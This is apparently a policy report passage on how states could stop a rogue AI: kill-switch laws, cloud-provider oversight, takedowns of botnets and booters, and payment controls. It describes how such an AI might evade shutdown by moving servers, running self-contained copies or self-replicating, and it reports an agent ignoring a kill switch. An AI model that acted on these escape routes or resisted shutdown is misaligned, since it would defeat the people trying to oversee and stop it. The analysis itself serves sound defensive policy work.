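In late November 2026, the United States still had no dedicated law for shutting down a dangerous AI. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic had relied on a licence requirement instead. The pending Homeland Security bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to throttle, suspend or shut down systems at risk of causing catastrophic damage, according to IT Pro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*. Members of Congress also introduced a Stop Rogue AI Act, which concerns standards for controlling agents, and an AI Emergency Button Act. On 16 September, the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill also called the AI Emergency Button Act.

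A duty on developers would help with a model that still runs on its developer's machines, but not with a copy running elsewhere. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told IT Pro that officials would have to find every copy before they could switch an AI off. Gary Barlet of Illumio, another security company, warned that a shutdown without clear standards could cause economic harm because so many businesses now depend on these models.

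California's government has made the most detailed proposal for limiting such a power. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that on 16 November the government recommended letting state officials halt a model when there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, withdraw the order once the immediate danger had passed, and investigate afterwards. The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them.

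In the KV case, a judge approved the action before it began. California's proposal would let officials act first and have a judge review the order later. This saves time against a fast opponent, but a wrongful order could do its damage before the hearing, so a clear definition of the emergency matters more than it does when a judge approves the action first. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticises the Californian and federal proposals for leaving the triggers undefined. If officials can decide for themselves what counts as compelling evidence, they could use the power to punish a developer that had offended the government.

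The European Union already has a similar power, though its purpose is to enforce market rules. Since August 2026, Article 93 of the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission call on the developer of a general-purpose AI model to limit the model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may first open a formal dialogue in which the developer can offer commitments. Developers that don't comply risk a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine. This power gives the Commission strong leverage over a company that wants European customers, but it does little against a criminal with a downloaded copy of a model, and it doesn't allow the Commission to switch off a data centre.

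China's powers are broader and less specific to AI. Its Cybersecurity Law lets the authorities restrict network communications in a particular area during a major security incident if the State Council, the country's cabinet, approves. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also let the internet regulator have other agencies block foreign services that break Chinese law. Neither provision requires a court's permission, so officials can act quickly, but companies get no independent review before a decision takes effect.

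Members of Britain's House of Lords called in September for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*). In an extreme case, the powers would have let the authorities switch off a whole data centre (Antipov, 2026, *Британия хочет красную кнопку для ИИ. В крайнем случае выключат целый дата-центр*). The government rejected the idea within days because blocking a model inside Britain would achieve little if people elsewhere could still use or build it (Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, citing the BBC). This is a fair objection to a switch that only blocks British users, but a weaker one when the dangerous system is running in a British data centre.

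Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament, introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage national security by overcoming or sidelining human authorities. The bill would also monitor and restrict the resources needed to build such a system. Its second reading was due on 13 November, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave it little chance of passing without government support.

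In October the government sought a different power, to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes this new clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and objects to how much discretion it would give ministers. Inspection could show the government which systems were dangerous before any of them escaped, but it would not stop an AI. A foreign company with no staff, customers or assets in Britain could also refuse to cooperate.

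## Control over cloud providers

A cloud provider rents out computers in its data centres to customers, who use them over the internet. The hosting companies in the example of the four servers are cloud providers, and the agency needs their help to find the opponent and switch it off. How much they help depends on what they can see without reading their customers' files, and on whether they will act.

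### What a provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that cloud providers already record who pays, how they pay, how many machines they use and for how long, for billing and planning. Providers also collect basic technical data on how the hardware is being used. A provider could probably tell from this information whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one on a large scale.

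It can also estimate how much computing a customer has done:

operations = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed in use × seconds

Suppose a customer who claims to run a design studio rents two servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 per cent of top speed for 30 days, the sixteen chips do about 1.7 × 10²² operations. President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. At the same rate, the studio would need about 500 years to do that many.

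But sixteen chips are enough to run a strong model that somebody else has trained. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80, so thirteen chips can hold it. The provider can't easily tell what such a model is doing. Heim and colleagues conclude that a provider can't check the details of a customer's work without looking at the customer's code or data. A technique called confidential computing might one day let customers prove such details without revealing anything else.

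### One customer, four roles

Heim and colleagues want providers to act as intermediaries between governments and AI companies, much as banks do in the fight against money laundering. They describe four roles: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer.

As a securer, the provider protects its customers' models from theft. If the design studio is a front for criminals, they may want to copy a stronger model that another company keeps in the same data centre. The provider separates the two customers' machines, guards the building and updates the hardware's built-in software. Heim and colleagues think such measures are probably enough against opportunistic thieves if customers also invest in their own security, but not against persistent, well-resourced experts. This role matters even if the state never suspends anyone, because a stolen model can become an unrestricted AI that its developer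 no longer controls.

As a record keeper, the provider stores the studio's name, payment details and hours of use, but doesn't have to examine them. If investigators later trace an attack to one of the sixteen chips, they can get a warrant for the records and find out who was paying. Providers can already keep these records, but records alone help only after somebody has noticed the attack.

Verification means checking what the customer claims. The provider might ask for proof that the studio exists, then compare its use of the chips with its stated business. If the chips seem to be running a language model day and night when the studio said it was rendering furniture, the provider can ask for an explanation, as a bank does with an odd transfer. The studio may have a good one, such as running a chatbot for its customers.

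As an enforcer, the provider can slow the studio's work, stop one task, or close the account and report it. Closing an account is easy because the provider controls the hardware. Unlike a switch inside the AI's own software, this doesn't depend on the AI obeying a command. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* mentions an OpenAI agent that failed to respond to a kill switch and kept running until people stopped it by hand. Blocking one dangerous model across all accounts is much harder, since the provider would have to know which model each customer was running.

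Heim and colleagues keep verification and enforcement separate because the reason for a suspension may come from outside the provider. In the case of the four servers, the agency could bring the provider an address and a court order even if the provider had noticed nothing.

Suspicion alone is a poor reason to close accounts. Suppose ten of the 100,000 customers who rent AI chips from a provider are hostile, and a check catches 90 per cent of hostile customers but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It would flag nine hostile customers and about 1,000 innocent ones. Whenever hostile customers are rare, most flagged accounts will be innocent unless the check is extremely accurate. Someone then has to review each flagged account, and the opponent can keep working in the meantime.

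Partly for such reasons, the scheme leaves small customers alone and concentrates on companies whose computing costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. There are few of them, and privacy laws generally protect companies less than individuals. This focus makes sense for overseeing the developers of the most advanced models, but it would miss the studio, which could run an AI that attacks a ministry while using too little computing to attract attention.

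### The rules at the end of 2026

Heim and colleagues used Executive Order 14110 as their case study. The order called for know-your-customer checks, which require a company to identify its customers before serving them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to identify foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models that could help in cyberattacks. According to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, the proposal carried civil and criminal penalties and would have let the government prohibit service to certain customers.

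The revocation removed only part of the rule's legal basis. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on "Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities" and Artificial Intelligence* traces the rest to the earlier Executive Order 13984 of 2021, which relies on a national emergency over cyberattacks. The president extended that emergency in March 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026). But AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an archive of AI laws and proposals, listed the rule as unfinished in 2025, and no final version seems to have followed. Even a final version would not have covered an American criminal who rented American servers.

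A narrower rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American AI chips, but they could rent time on them in other countries. The rule requires a licence to supply such chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea among the 22 embargoed countries, and gives the limit as the maximum computing power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

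The rule also covers chips that a data centre already owns. If a Malaysian data centre starts renting too much computing to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The United States can therefore pressure foreign providers that its courts cannot reach, as long as those providers want to buy more American chips.

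The rule introduces know-your-customer checks through suppliers, who are expected to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. If the data centre can't or won't give enough information, the supplier has to resolve the problem before going ahead, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Because the rule also covers services sold through intermediaries, providers may need to know their customers' customers.

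None of this would affect the studio. Its sixteen chips are about a fiftieth of the limit, and the limit applies only to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in a restricted country. The rule is meant to keep large amounts of computing from rival states, and it shouldn't count as protection against criminals or a rogue AI.

The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, and it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it clearer authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bill has not become law, which leaves doubt about whether BIS can impose everything in the rule. Senator McCormick's office (2025) said in a statement supporting the Senate's version of the bill that BIS had "no authority to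 require a license" for this kind of access, and a company challenging the rule in court could quote that statement. BIS also claims that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023, a position that the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks at length.

The House of Representatives passed its version of the bill after a debate in January 2026. The Senate version covers only the rental of basic computing infrastructure, so a restricted company could still train a model on a managed platform, where the provider manages more of the software. The House version seems to include finished software, which would give BIS authority over access to AI models as well as chips. A brief from the AI policy institute IAPS, *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, recommends adding managed platforms to the Senate version and warns against giving officials sweeping control over ordinary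 software.

Another bill, the Cloud Security Act of June 2026, would allow but not require providers to tell the Commerce Department when they suspect misuse by foreign adversaries (IANS, 2026, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*).

Other governments impose different duties on providers. China's 2022 law against telecom and online fraud requires companies to check the real identity of anyone who rents servers or cloud services. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting companies to tell the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, but it forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor customers. Larger data centres in the EU must also report their energy use. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Officials can use energy figures to find out where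 large amounts of computing take place, but not who is using it.

### What lies outside the largest providers

The cloud market is concentrated, but a small customer refused by the largest providers could probably still find another. Synergy Research Group, a market analyst, put Amazon's share of world spending on cloud infrastructure at about 30 per cent in mid-2025, Microsoft's at 20 and Google's at 13. An American order to all three would cover about 63 per cent of the market, well short of the near monopoly that Fishman thinks a chokepoint requires. The rest includes large Chinese providers such as Alibaba and Tencent, which an American court can't easily reach, and many small companies that may do little checking of their customers.

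If one provider closes its account, an opponent that needs only sixteen chips can turn to many of these other sellers. Each provider sees only what happens on its own machines, so Heim and colleagues want providers to report in a standard form that lets regulators piece together the activity of a customer who uses several. Such reports would help most against criminals who rent chips and against a rogue AI that has to rent them. A rogue AI has no passport or company registration, so a serious identity check could be a bigger obstacle for it than for a gang, although banks' experience with false identities suggests that some would get through.

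An opponent that needs thousands of chips has fewer providers to choose from, and they can hardly overlook it. Even so, as export controls cut chip sales to China, demand shifted to neighbouring countries on a large scale. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the top importers of advanced American chips, and many of the new data centres there rented computing to Chinese companies. IAPS cites reports that China could rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100 chips, which would increase its total supply of advanced AI computing by about 60 per cent. If those reports are right, ending the rentals would be a serious loss to China but would leave it with most of its computing.

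A cloud provider has no control over machines that an opponent owns, whether they are a criminal's own hardware running an open-weight model or a state's data centres. Some hijacked machines may be in a provider's data centre under an innocent customer's name. The provider could switch those off, but the customer would lose the use of them. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic has warned that a self-replicating AI worm could spread without data centres, in which case the first of the five conditions would fail.

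Closing one cloud account costs little and doesn't affect other customers, so control over cloud providers meets the condition about cost more easily than most levers do. Heim and colleagues also consider it more precise than restricting chip sales. The larger cost comes later, because foreign governments that expect American providers to monitor customers for the US government may buy from other providers. Heim and colleagues say their scheme depends on many countries adopting it, because AI work could otherwise move to places with weaker rules.

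### When the owner is a private company

A state rarely owns the cloud services it wants to use for leverage, so it depends on companies with their own lawyers, customers and interests. These companies may be slow to act even when they want to comply. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns data centres that their existing contracts may not entitle them to the information the November rule requires. Such a provider may have to renegotiate with a customer before it can find out who is really using its chips.

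Companies also cut off customers without an order from their own government. In July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian company Rosneft. Microsoft then cut off Nayara's email and Teams accounts, although Nayara argued that neither American nor Indian law required this. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court and moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider. Microsoft restored the service about a week after suspending it.

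The suspension worked immediately, but Nayara recovered quickly because it could go to court and a local company could replace part of what it had lost. A criminal gang could not realistically sue Microsoft, though it could look for another provider. Email is also much easier to replace than several thousand AI chips, so the case is better evidence about small customers than about a state-backed developer. The suspension also gave other Indian companies a reason to keep a local alternative ready.

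A company can also cut off more than the government clearly asked for. In June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that relied on controls meant for foreign military intelligence. The letter referred to sending or taking the models out of the United States. According to IAPS, it was unclear whether this covered foreigners using the models over the internet while the models stayed on American machines. Anthropic evidently assumed it did, and everyone lost access. Customers could do little until the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

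A cloud provider is a less reliable check when it is also the AI developer or the developer's business partner. Microsoft has partnered with OpenAI, Amazon and Google have partnered with Anthropic, and some developers run their own data centres. Such a provider might have to report a company in which it has invested billions, or report itself. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to internal use, so that a company couldn't avoid them by claiming to have no customer. But a regulator would then need an independent way to check the company's records.

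Companies also try to shape the laws that would let a state give them orders. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if there was an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that only a federal judge in Washington could order the suspension, at the Commerce Department's request, and that the draft bars every other department and agency from suspending a model. Under such a law, a security agency that found a dangerous model on a developer's servers would first have to persuade the Commerce Department to go to court.

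## Evidence from takedowns of criminal networks and worms

Police and technology companies have been fighting hostile software that runs on other people's machines for almost two decades. Their main method is the takedown, a coordinated operation that seizes or disables a hostile network's servers, domain names or accounts. No past opponent was an advanced AI, but past takedowns show how well this method works against an opponent that can move elsewhere.

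### Conficker

Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. It used a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed in October 2008, but one security company estimated that 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked the fix three months later. On 20 November, a research institute's monitoring system was detecting about 3,000 infected computers an hour, most of them carrying older worms. By nine the next morning, it was detecting 115,000 an hour.

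The fullest account of the response to the Conficker worm is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review that the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned. It draws on interviews with 15 members of the group that fought the worm. Members also corrected the draft, so the review is partly a self-assessment, although several insisted that it include the failures.

To get instructions from the worm's author, each infected computer calculated a new list of 250 domain names every day and tried to contact them, because defenders could easily have blocked a single fixed address. The author could calculate the same list and had to register only one of the names. But researchers soon worked out the formula and could shut the author out by registering each day's 250 names first. Registering the names did not let them take over the infected computers, because the worm accepted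 only instructions encrypted by the author.

The security company FireEye had recently tried the same method against Srizbi, a botnet that sent spam. It kept the operators out for about two weeks, but they regained control when it could no longer afford to continue.

Conficker's opponents avoided most of this cost by going to the registries, the organisations that run domain endings such as .com. Three companies managed all five endings that the first version of the worm used. A second version, released in late December, added three country endings, including China's .cn, and the Chinese authorities agreed to block the names there. ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates domain names worldwide, waived its fees. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 2* (2009) calls the registries' help vital, because blocking names was more efficient and far cheaper than buying them. When infected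 computers looked for instructions, they reached the defenders' servers, which recorded the computers' locations. When the Working Group announced itself on 12 February 2009, it had already registered every name on the worm's lists for the next ten days.

The author released a new version before the end of the month. From 1 April, it would generate 50,000 names a day under more than 100 endings, and each computer would try 500 of them. Suppose the defenders failed to block one name in every 100,000. They would miss one about every 400 days with 250 names a day, but one every two days with 50,000. If each computer picked its 500 names at random, it would have a 1 per cent chance of trying the missed name that day, so the author would still reach about 10,000 out of a million computers.

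The group had less than three weeks to win the cooperation of registries in over 100 countries. ICANN had never tried to coordinate an emergency response with all of them. Some registries said they needed a court order to block a name somebody already owned, a few said the request would break their national rules, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. The vast majority cooperated. According to the Rendon Group, the defenders blocked every name on 1 April, and the worm's author did nothing that day.

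By then, nearly a million computers had moved to the new version, partly because human error had left two or three names unregistered in March. The new version also let infected computers pass updates directly to each other, without using domain names. About a week after 1 April, the author used this route to install a program for sending spam and selling fake antivirus software, probably for a paying criminal group. Control of the domain names could not prevent that, but it did keep the author from reaching the much larger number of computers with older versions, which had to use the blocked names.

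All but one of the members interviewed thought the group had at least partly succeeded in preventing a major attack. They may be right, but nobody identified the botnet's author or learned its purpose. The publicity may have frightened the author off, or the author may never have planned anything worse than fraud.

By its own account, the group failed to clean up the infected computers. A year after the worm appeared, between 5 and 13 million computers still carried its older versions. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) found in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* that nearly a million were still infected six years after the defenders had taken over the worm's domain names. Several countries had set up national centres to help owners clean their machines, but the three researchers saw "no evidence for the impact" of the leading efforts (quoted in The Register, 2015). About 284,000 of the machines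 also carried the Gameover Zeus malware. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers did not think a botnet without a controller was worth cleaning up.

The defence was also hard to sustain. Volunteers checked the lists every day, often at night and on top of full-time jobs, and many burned out. They had to investigate each domain name that already had an owner, and sometimes shut down a legitimate site by mistake. One name on the list for March belonged to Southwest Airlines, which had to redirect it to keep millions of infected computers from overloading its website. Some country registries later stopped blocking names for the newest version of the worm because of the work involved and because they were unsure whether their own laws allowed it.

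Governments did little of this work. One member described the American government's part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge", although it funded some of the research into the worm's code. Conficker is therefore strong evidence that a few intermediaries can cut off a hostile network across borders, but much weaker evidence of what a state can make them do. Registries had no reason to protect the worm, since it infected computers in nearly every country and no government claimed it.

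### Attack-for-hire services

Police have played a larger role against booters, websites that rent out denial-of-service attacks. These attacks send a target so much traffic that it goes offline. Customers pay perhaps 10 to 20 dollars a month and need almost no technical skill. Many are teenagers who want to disrupt an online game or a school exam.

Booters are unusually good evidence because researchers can count their attacks before and after a police operation. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used two sets of data. The first covered five years of attacks, recorded by decoy machines that booters unknowingly used to relay traffic. The second was the running totals of attacks that booters publish to attract customers. Attacks fell at the same times and for similar periods in both sets, which makes it less likely that the booters had invented their figures.

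Attacks rise and fall with school holidays and had been growing for years, so a simple comparison of the weeks before and after an operation would be misleading. Collier and colleagues instead estimated how many attacks to expect each week from June 2016 to April 2019:

log(expected attacks) = constant + growth trend + time of year + β × (1 during the period of the police action, otherwise 0)

The action multiplies the expected number of attacks by e^β. For an FBI operation in December 2018, β was −0.393, so attacks were about 32 per cent lower than the model would otherwise have predicted (e^−0.393 ≈ 0.68).

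Vu, Kristoff and colleagues used a similar model in *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) to study a larger campaign by American, British and Dutch police that began in December 2022. They had four sources of attack data. They also hosted the warning page shown on the seized sites, so they could record who still visited.

| Action | What happened | Fall in attacks | How long it lasted | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
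| HackForums, October 2016 | A large hacking forum closed its booter market | 30% | 13 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Webstresser, April 2018 | Police seized one large booter and arrested its alleged administrators | 21% | 3 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| FBI operation, December 2018 | The FBI seized 15 domain names and announced three arrests | 32% | 10 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| First wave, December 2022 | The FBI seized 49 domain names belonging to 48 booters | 20–40% | At most about 6 weeks | Vu and colleagues |
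| Second wave, May 2023 | American authorities seized 13 domain names belonging to 11 booters | No significant fall | – | Vu and colleagues |

These figures probably somewhat overstate how effective the operations were. Collier and colleagues looked for unusual dips in the data and matched them to known events, so some of the matches could be coincidences. The first wave in 2022 came just before Christmas, and two of the four data sources also showed a significant fall the previous Christmas, when there was no takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper limit.

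Differences between countries are better evidence that the police caused the falls in attacks. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks fell significantly on targets in the United States, Germany and Poland but not in Russia. Attacks on Dutch targets more than doubled, presumably in revenge for the Dutch police leading the operation. A state that uses its control of law, infrastructure or physical force has to expect this kind of retaliation.

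The longest effect in the table followed a phone call between an FBI agent and the owner of HackForums, who then closed the part of the site where booters advertised. No single replacement became as important, so customers had more trouble finding a service. An advertising campaign by Britain's National Crime Agency may have worked even longer. For about six months from December 2017, the agency bought Google advertisements that warned people searching for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while those on American targets continued to rise. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, but growth resumed soon after it ended.

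### How the booters came back

Blocked activity moved to other suppliers in several ways. After the first wave in 2022, 25 of the 48 booters returned, half of them within 19 hours. Most kept their name and changed only the domain ending, for example from example.com to example.net. The second wave came almost five months later, so a booter that returned in 19 hours was offline for less than 1 per cent of the time between the waves. All 11 booters seized in the second wave came back. Nine of them had also been seized in the first, and by then they typically needed only an hour to put a newly registered domain name into service.

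The booters also moved away from companies that American police could easily reach. The share of seized domain names registered in the United States fell from 88 per cent in the first wave to 69 per cent in the second. The number of domains is small, but the drop fits the usual pattern of displacement. The FBI had already left one large booter to local police because its servers and domain names were outside the United States.

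Yet the booters that returned attracted 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits at their new addresses than at their old ones. Twenty-three of the 48 never reopened, and one operator told customers that the business had become risky and unsustainable. Total attacks still recovered within about six weeks, probably because customers moved to new booters or other methods. Two large services that together reported more than half of all attacks survived both waves. If Vu and colleagues had measured only the seized booters, the operation would have looked like a lasting success.

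A takedown does more damage when many services depend on the one that police seize. Webstresser sold its capacity to smaller booters, and several of them disappeared when it did. In December 2018 the FBI closed two of the three largest booters. The third then held about 60 per cent of the market, which made it both stronger and a more obvious target for police.

The researchers concluded that repeated operations can make the booter business smaller and less reliable for a while but will not stop committed operators. Some of the researchers had helped the police choose which booters to seize, so they had some reason to report a success instead.

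### Emotet and LockBit

More serious criminals have also recovered from takedowns. Emotet was a botnet whose operators sold other gangs access to infected computers. In January 2021, police from eight countries took control of its servers, and Ukrainian police arrested two people. The police then used the botnet's own update system to remove the malware from infected machines, which Conficker's opponents had been unable to do. But Emotet was back in November. Its operators rebuilt it with the help of another botnet, TrickBot, which installed new copies on machines it already controlled.

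LockBit rented out ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Its customers carried out the attacks and shared the proceeds with LockBit. In February 2024 an international operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency seized LockBit's servers and the website where it published stolen files. Vu and colleagues mention that LockBit resurfaced after a week, faster than Emotet did.

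But the police had also attacked LockBit's reputation. They published information about the group on its own website, and affiliates who logged in found a message that the police had their details. The police also announced that LockBit had kept data that victims had paid it to delete. In May, British, American and Australian authorities named the man they believed to be its leader. LockBit could replace its servers within days, but affiliates now had reason to fear that working with it would expose them, and victims had less reason to pay. The group continued to operate but did not regain its former position.

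The National Crime Agency had used a milder version of this tactic against booters. It set up fake booter sites, collected registrations and then warned the people who signed up. The sites received only about 7,000 visits in two months, but forum users began telling each other that any booter might be a police trap.

### What changes when the opponent is an AI

LockBit and the booters needed strangers to find and trust them. An AI that attacks a ministry has no customers, so it would lose nothing by moving to an address that nobody knows. The relevant figure for such an AI is the 19 hours that a typical returning booter took to get back online, rather than the 80 to 90 per cent of visits that it lost. Software could probably get a site back online faster than a booter's owner could.

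The threat of arrest would also have less effect on a rogue AI, which has no operator. That threat is a likely reason many booter operators gave up, although they could have bought another domain name for a few dollars. Copies of one AI might trust each other more than criminals do, but they would still need a way to tell a real copy from one that the police controlled. Conficker's author used encryption for a similar purpose.

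Whether the Conficker method would work against an AI depends on where its model runs. Many agents are small programs that send each question to a large model on a remote server. If such an agent spread to thousands of machines, defenders could disable every copy by cutting the connection to the model, much as the registries cut off Conficker's author. If each copy carried its own model, blocking its connections might stop the copies from coordinating, but each could continue alone because it would need no outside instructions.

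Each copy of an AI that carried a trillion-parameter model would need about thirteen of the best AI chips, so it could spread to far fewer machines than Conficker, which could infect almost any unpatched Windows computer. Clean-up might also be easier, because a company with thirteen expensive chips probably has staff who would notice if someone else were using them. With Conficker, nobody could reach the owners of millions of infected home computers, many of whom never knew they were infected. This advantage shrinks as small models become more capable.

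The AI would also have to copy itself and get new computing power without being stopped. In late 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models' success rates on tests of some skills needed for self-replication had passed 60 per cent, but it judged the models unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions. Developers have released considerably stronger models since then, so a state should not rely on that judgement for long.

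## Control over payments

An AI that acts only through computers still needs money. Companies that rent out servers, register domain names or sell access to their AI models require a card number or a bank transfer first. People who do physical jobs for the AI, such as collecting a parcel, expect wages. The AI could avoid most of the server rent by hijacking machines, but it would still have to pay for domain names, model access and labor.

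An AI may need to pay only small sums for the chips it runs on. At an assumed price of $3 an hour for each chip, the sixteen chips in the cloud example would cost about $35,000 a month (16 × 3 × 720). To stop such an AI by cutting off its money, a state therefore has to cut off nearly all of it.

### Where a payment can be stopped

A card payment passes through the buyer's bank, a card network such as Visa or Mastercard, and the seller's bank. Any of the three can refuse it. If the opponent in the example pays for all four servers with one card, the agency can have the opponent's bank cancel the card. This would cut off payment for the fourth server too, even though its hosting company ignores the agency. That server may still run until the end of the month if the opponent has already paid for it until then.

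The owner of a cryptocurrency can send it from one blockchain address to another without a bank. Most sellers still want ordinary money, so the owner usually needs an exchange, a company that swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money and can refuse a customer. A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency whose issuer promises to redeem it for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one dollar. The issuer can freeze the coins at a particular address. Bitcoin has no issuer, so nobody can freeze bitcoins that their owner holds directly.

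### The banks behind spam

The best evidence on payments comes from the spam trade of about 2010. Spammers worked on commission for affiliate programmes, which ran online shops selling medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of this business that would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam and identified 45 affiliate programmes that dominated them.

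They then tried to buy goods 120 times, with a different prepaid Visa card each time. Banks authorised 76 of the payments and completed 56. The card issuer gave the researchers its records, which identified the seller's bank. Only 13 banks had handled the 76 payments. When the researchers weighted the programmes by how much spam advertised them, three banks handled payments for more than 95 per cent of the goods.

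That figure measures advertising, not sales, and it is based on the assumption that every shop in a programme used the same bank. The test purchases included only two exceptions, so the assumption seems reasonable.

Other parts of the business were concentrated too. A single Russian registrar had registered almost 40 per cent of the advertised domain names. But a spammer could easily switch registrars and buy a new name for less than a dollar. A merchant account, which a shop needs to take card payments, took longer to get. Levchenko and colleagues could find no provider that would open a working one in under five days. They kept placing orders over the next four months, and although many programmes changed banks, only one bank was new to the researchers.

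### What happened when banks closed the accounts

In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) tested whether closing accounts hurt the sellers. Starting in late 2011, brand owners made test purchases and complained to the card networks, which pressed the sellers' banks to act or face fines. The researchers had details of about 170 complaints. Over two years they also attempted 676 orders from 40 programmes selling medicines or software, and 429 succeeded. Those orders went through 30 banks.

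In all but a handful of cases, an account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The researchers compared what the sellers did next with what happened after other accounts fell out of use:

| Next order from the same programme | Accounts with no complaint (185) | Accounts with a complaint (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 67 (36%) | 5 (10%) |
| Went through a different bank | 84 (45%) | 33 (69%) |
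| No further order succeeded | 34 (18%) | 10 (21%) |

Complaints forced sellers to change banks far more often than they drove sellers out of business. Changing banks was expensive because banks that take risky merchants commonly hold back 10 per cent of a merchant's revenue for three to six months. A seller that lost its account could also lose the money held back, in many cases more than $1 million.

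The two trades had different results, which the averages don't show. Among software sellers, 6 of the 16 accounts with complaints were followed by no further successful order, compared with 8 of the 44 without. Among medicine sellers the figures were 4 of 32 and 26 of 141, so complaints didn't make failure more likely. These numbers are small, but messages inside the trade support them. One software programme told its affiliates in November 2011 that it was closing while it looked for a new bank, and a forum user soon reported that all the others had closed.

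McCoy and colleagues attribute the result to persistence. One large software manufacturer had pursued every programme and every new account, so a bank that accepted such a seller could expect trouble almost immediately. The campaign against medicine sellers was less consistent. Two programmes that sold software also survived by dropping that manufacturer's products, because only a brand's owner could complain about sales of its products and no other owner did. A state could avoid this problem by giving one authority the power to complain about any account.

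Sellers also became more suspicious of their customers and lost business as a result. When one pharmacy programme began asking new customers for photo identification, an affiliate reported that only about 10 per cent of his orders went through. Others disguised what they sold. In 2010 almost 90 per cent of the pharmacy payments carried the correct code for the type of goods, but in the last two months of the study about 70 per cent carried a wrong one.

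Later reports are less encouraging. When McCoy traced sellers of counterfeit luxury goods, 97 per cent of the cases led to three large Chinese banks, according to an NPR story (WUSF, 2016). The banks closed accounts after complaints, but the sellers reappeared, often at the same bank. Visa fined banks between $5,000 and $200,000, but McCoy thought Visa couldn't push them too hard because they gave it access to a huge market. According to the abstract of a talk he gave that year (USENIX, 2016), payment services that could withstand complaints had become essential to the counterfeit shops. The trade was still concentrated in a few banks, but they had less reason to cooperate.

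The method also depended on the sellers taking orders from anyone, because a buyer could then spend a few tens of dollars and learn which bank took the money. An AI that breaks into a ministry has nothing to sell, so investigators would have to find its payments another way, such as through a hosting company's records. The spam studies are therefore much better evidence about an AI that raises money from the public than about one that only spends it.

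### Ransoms paid in Bitcoin

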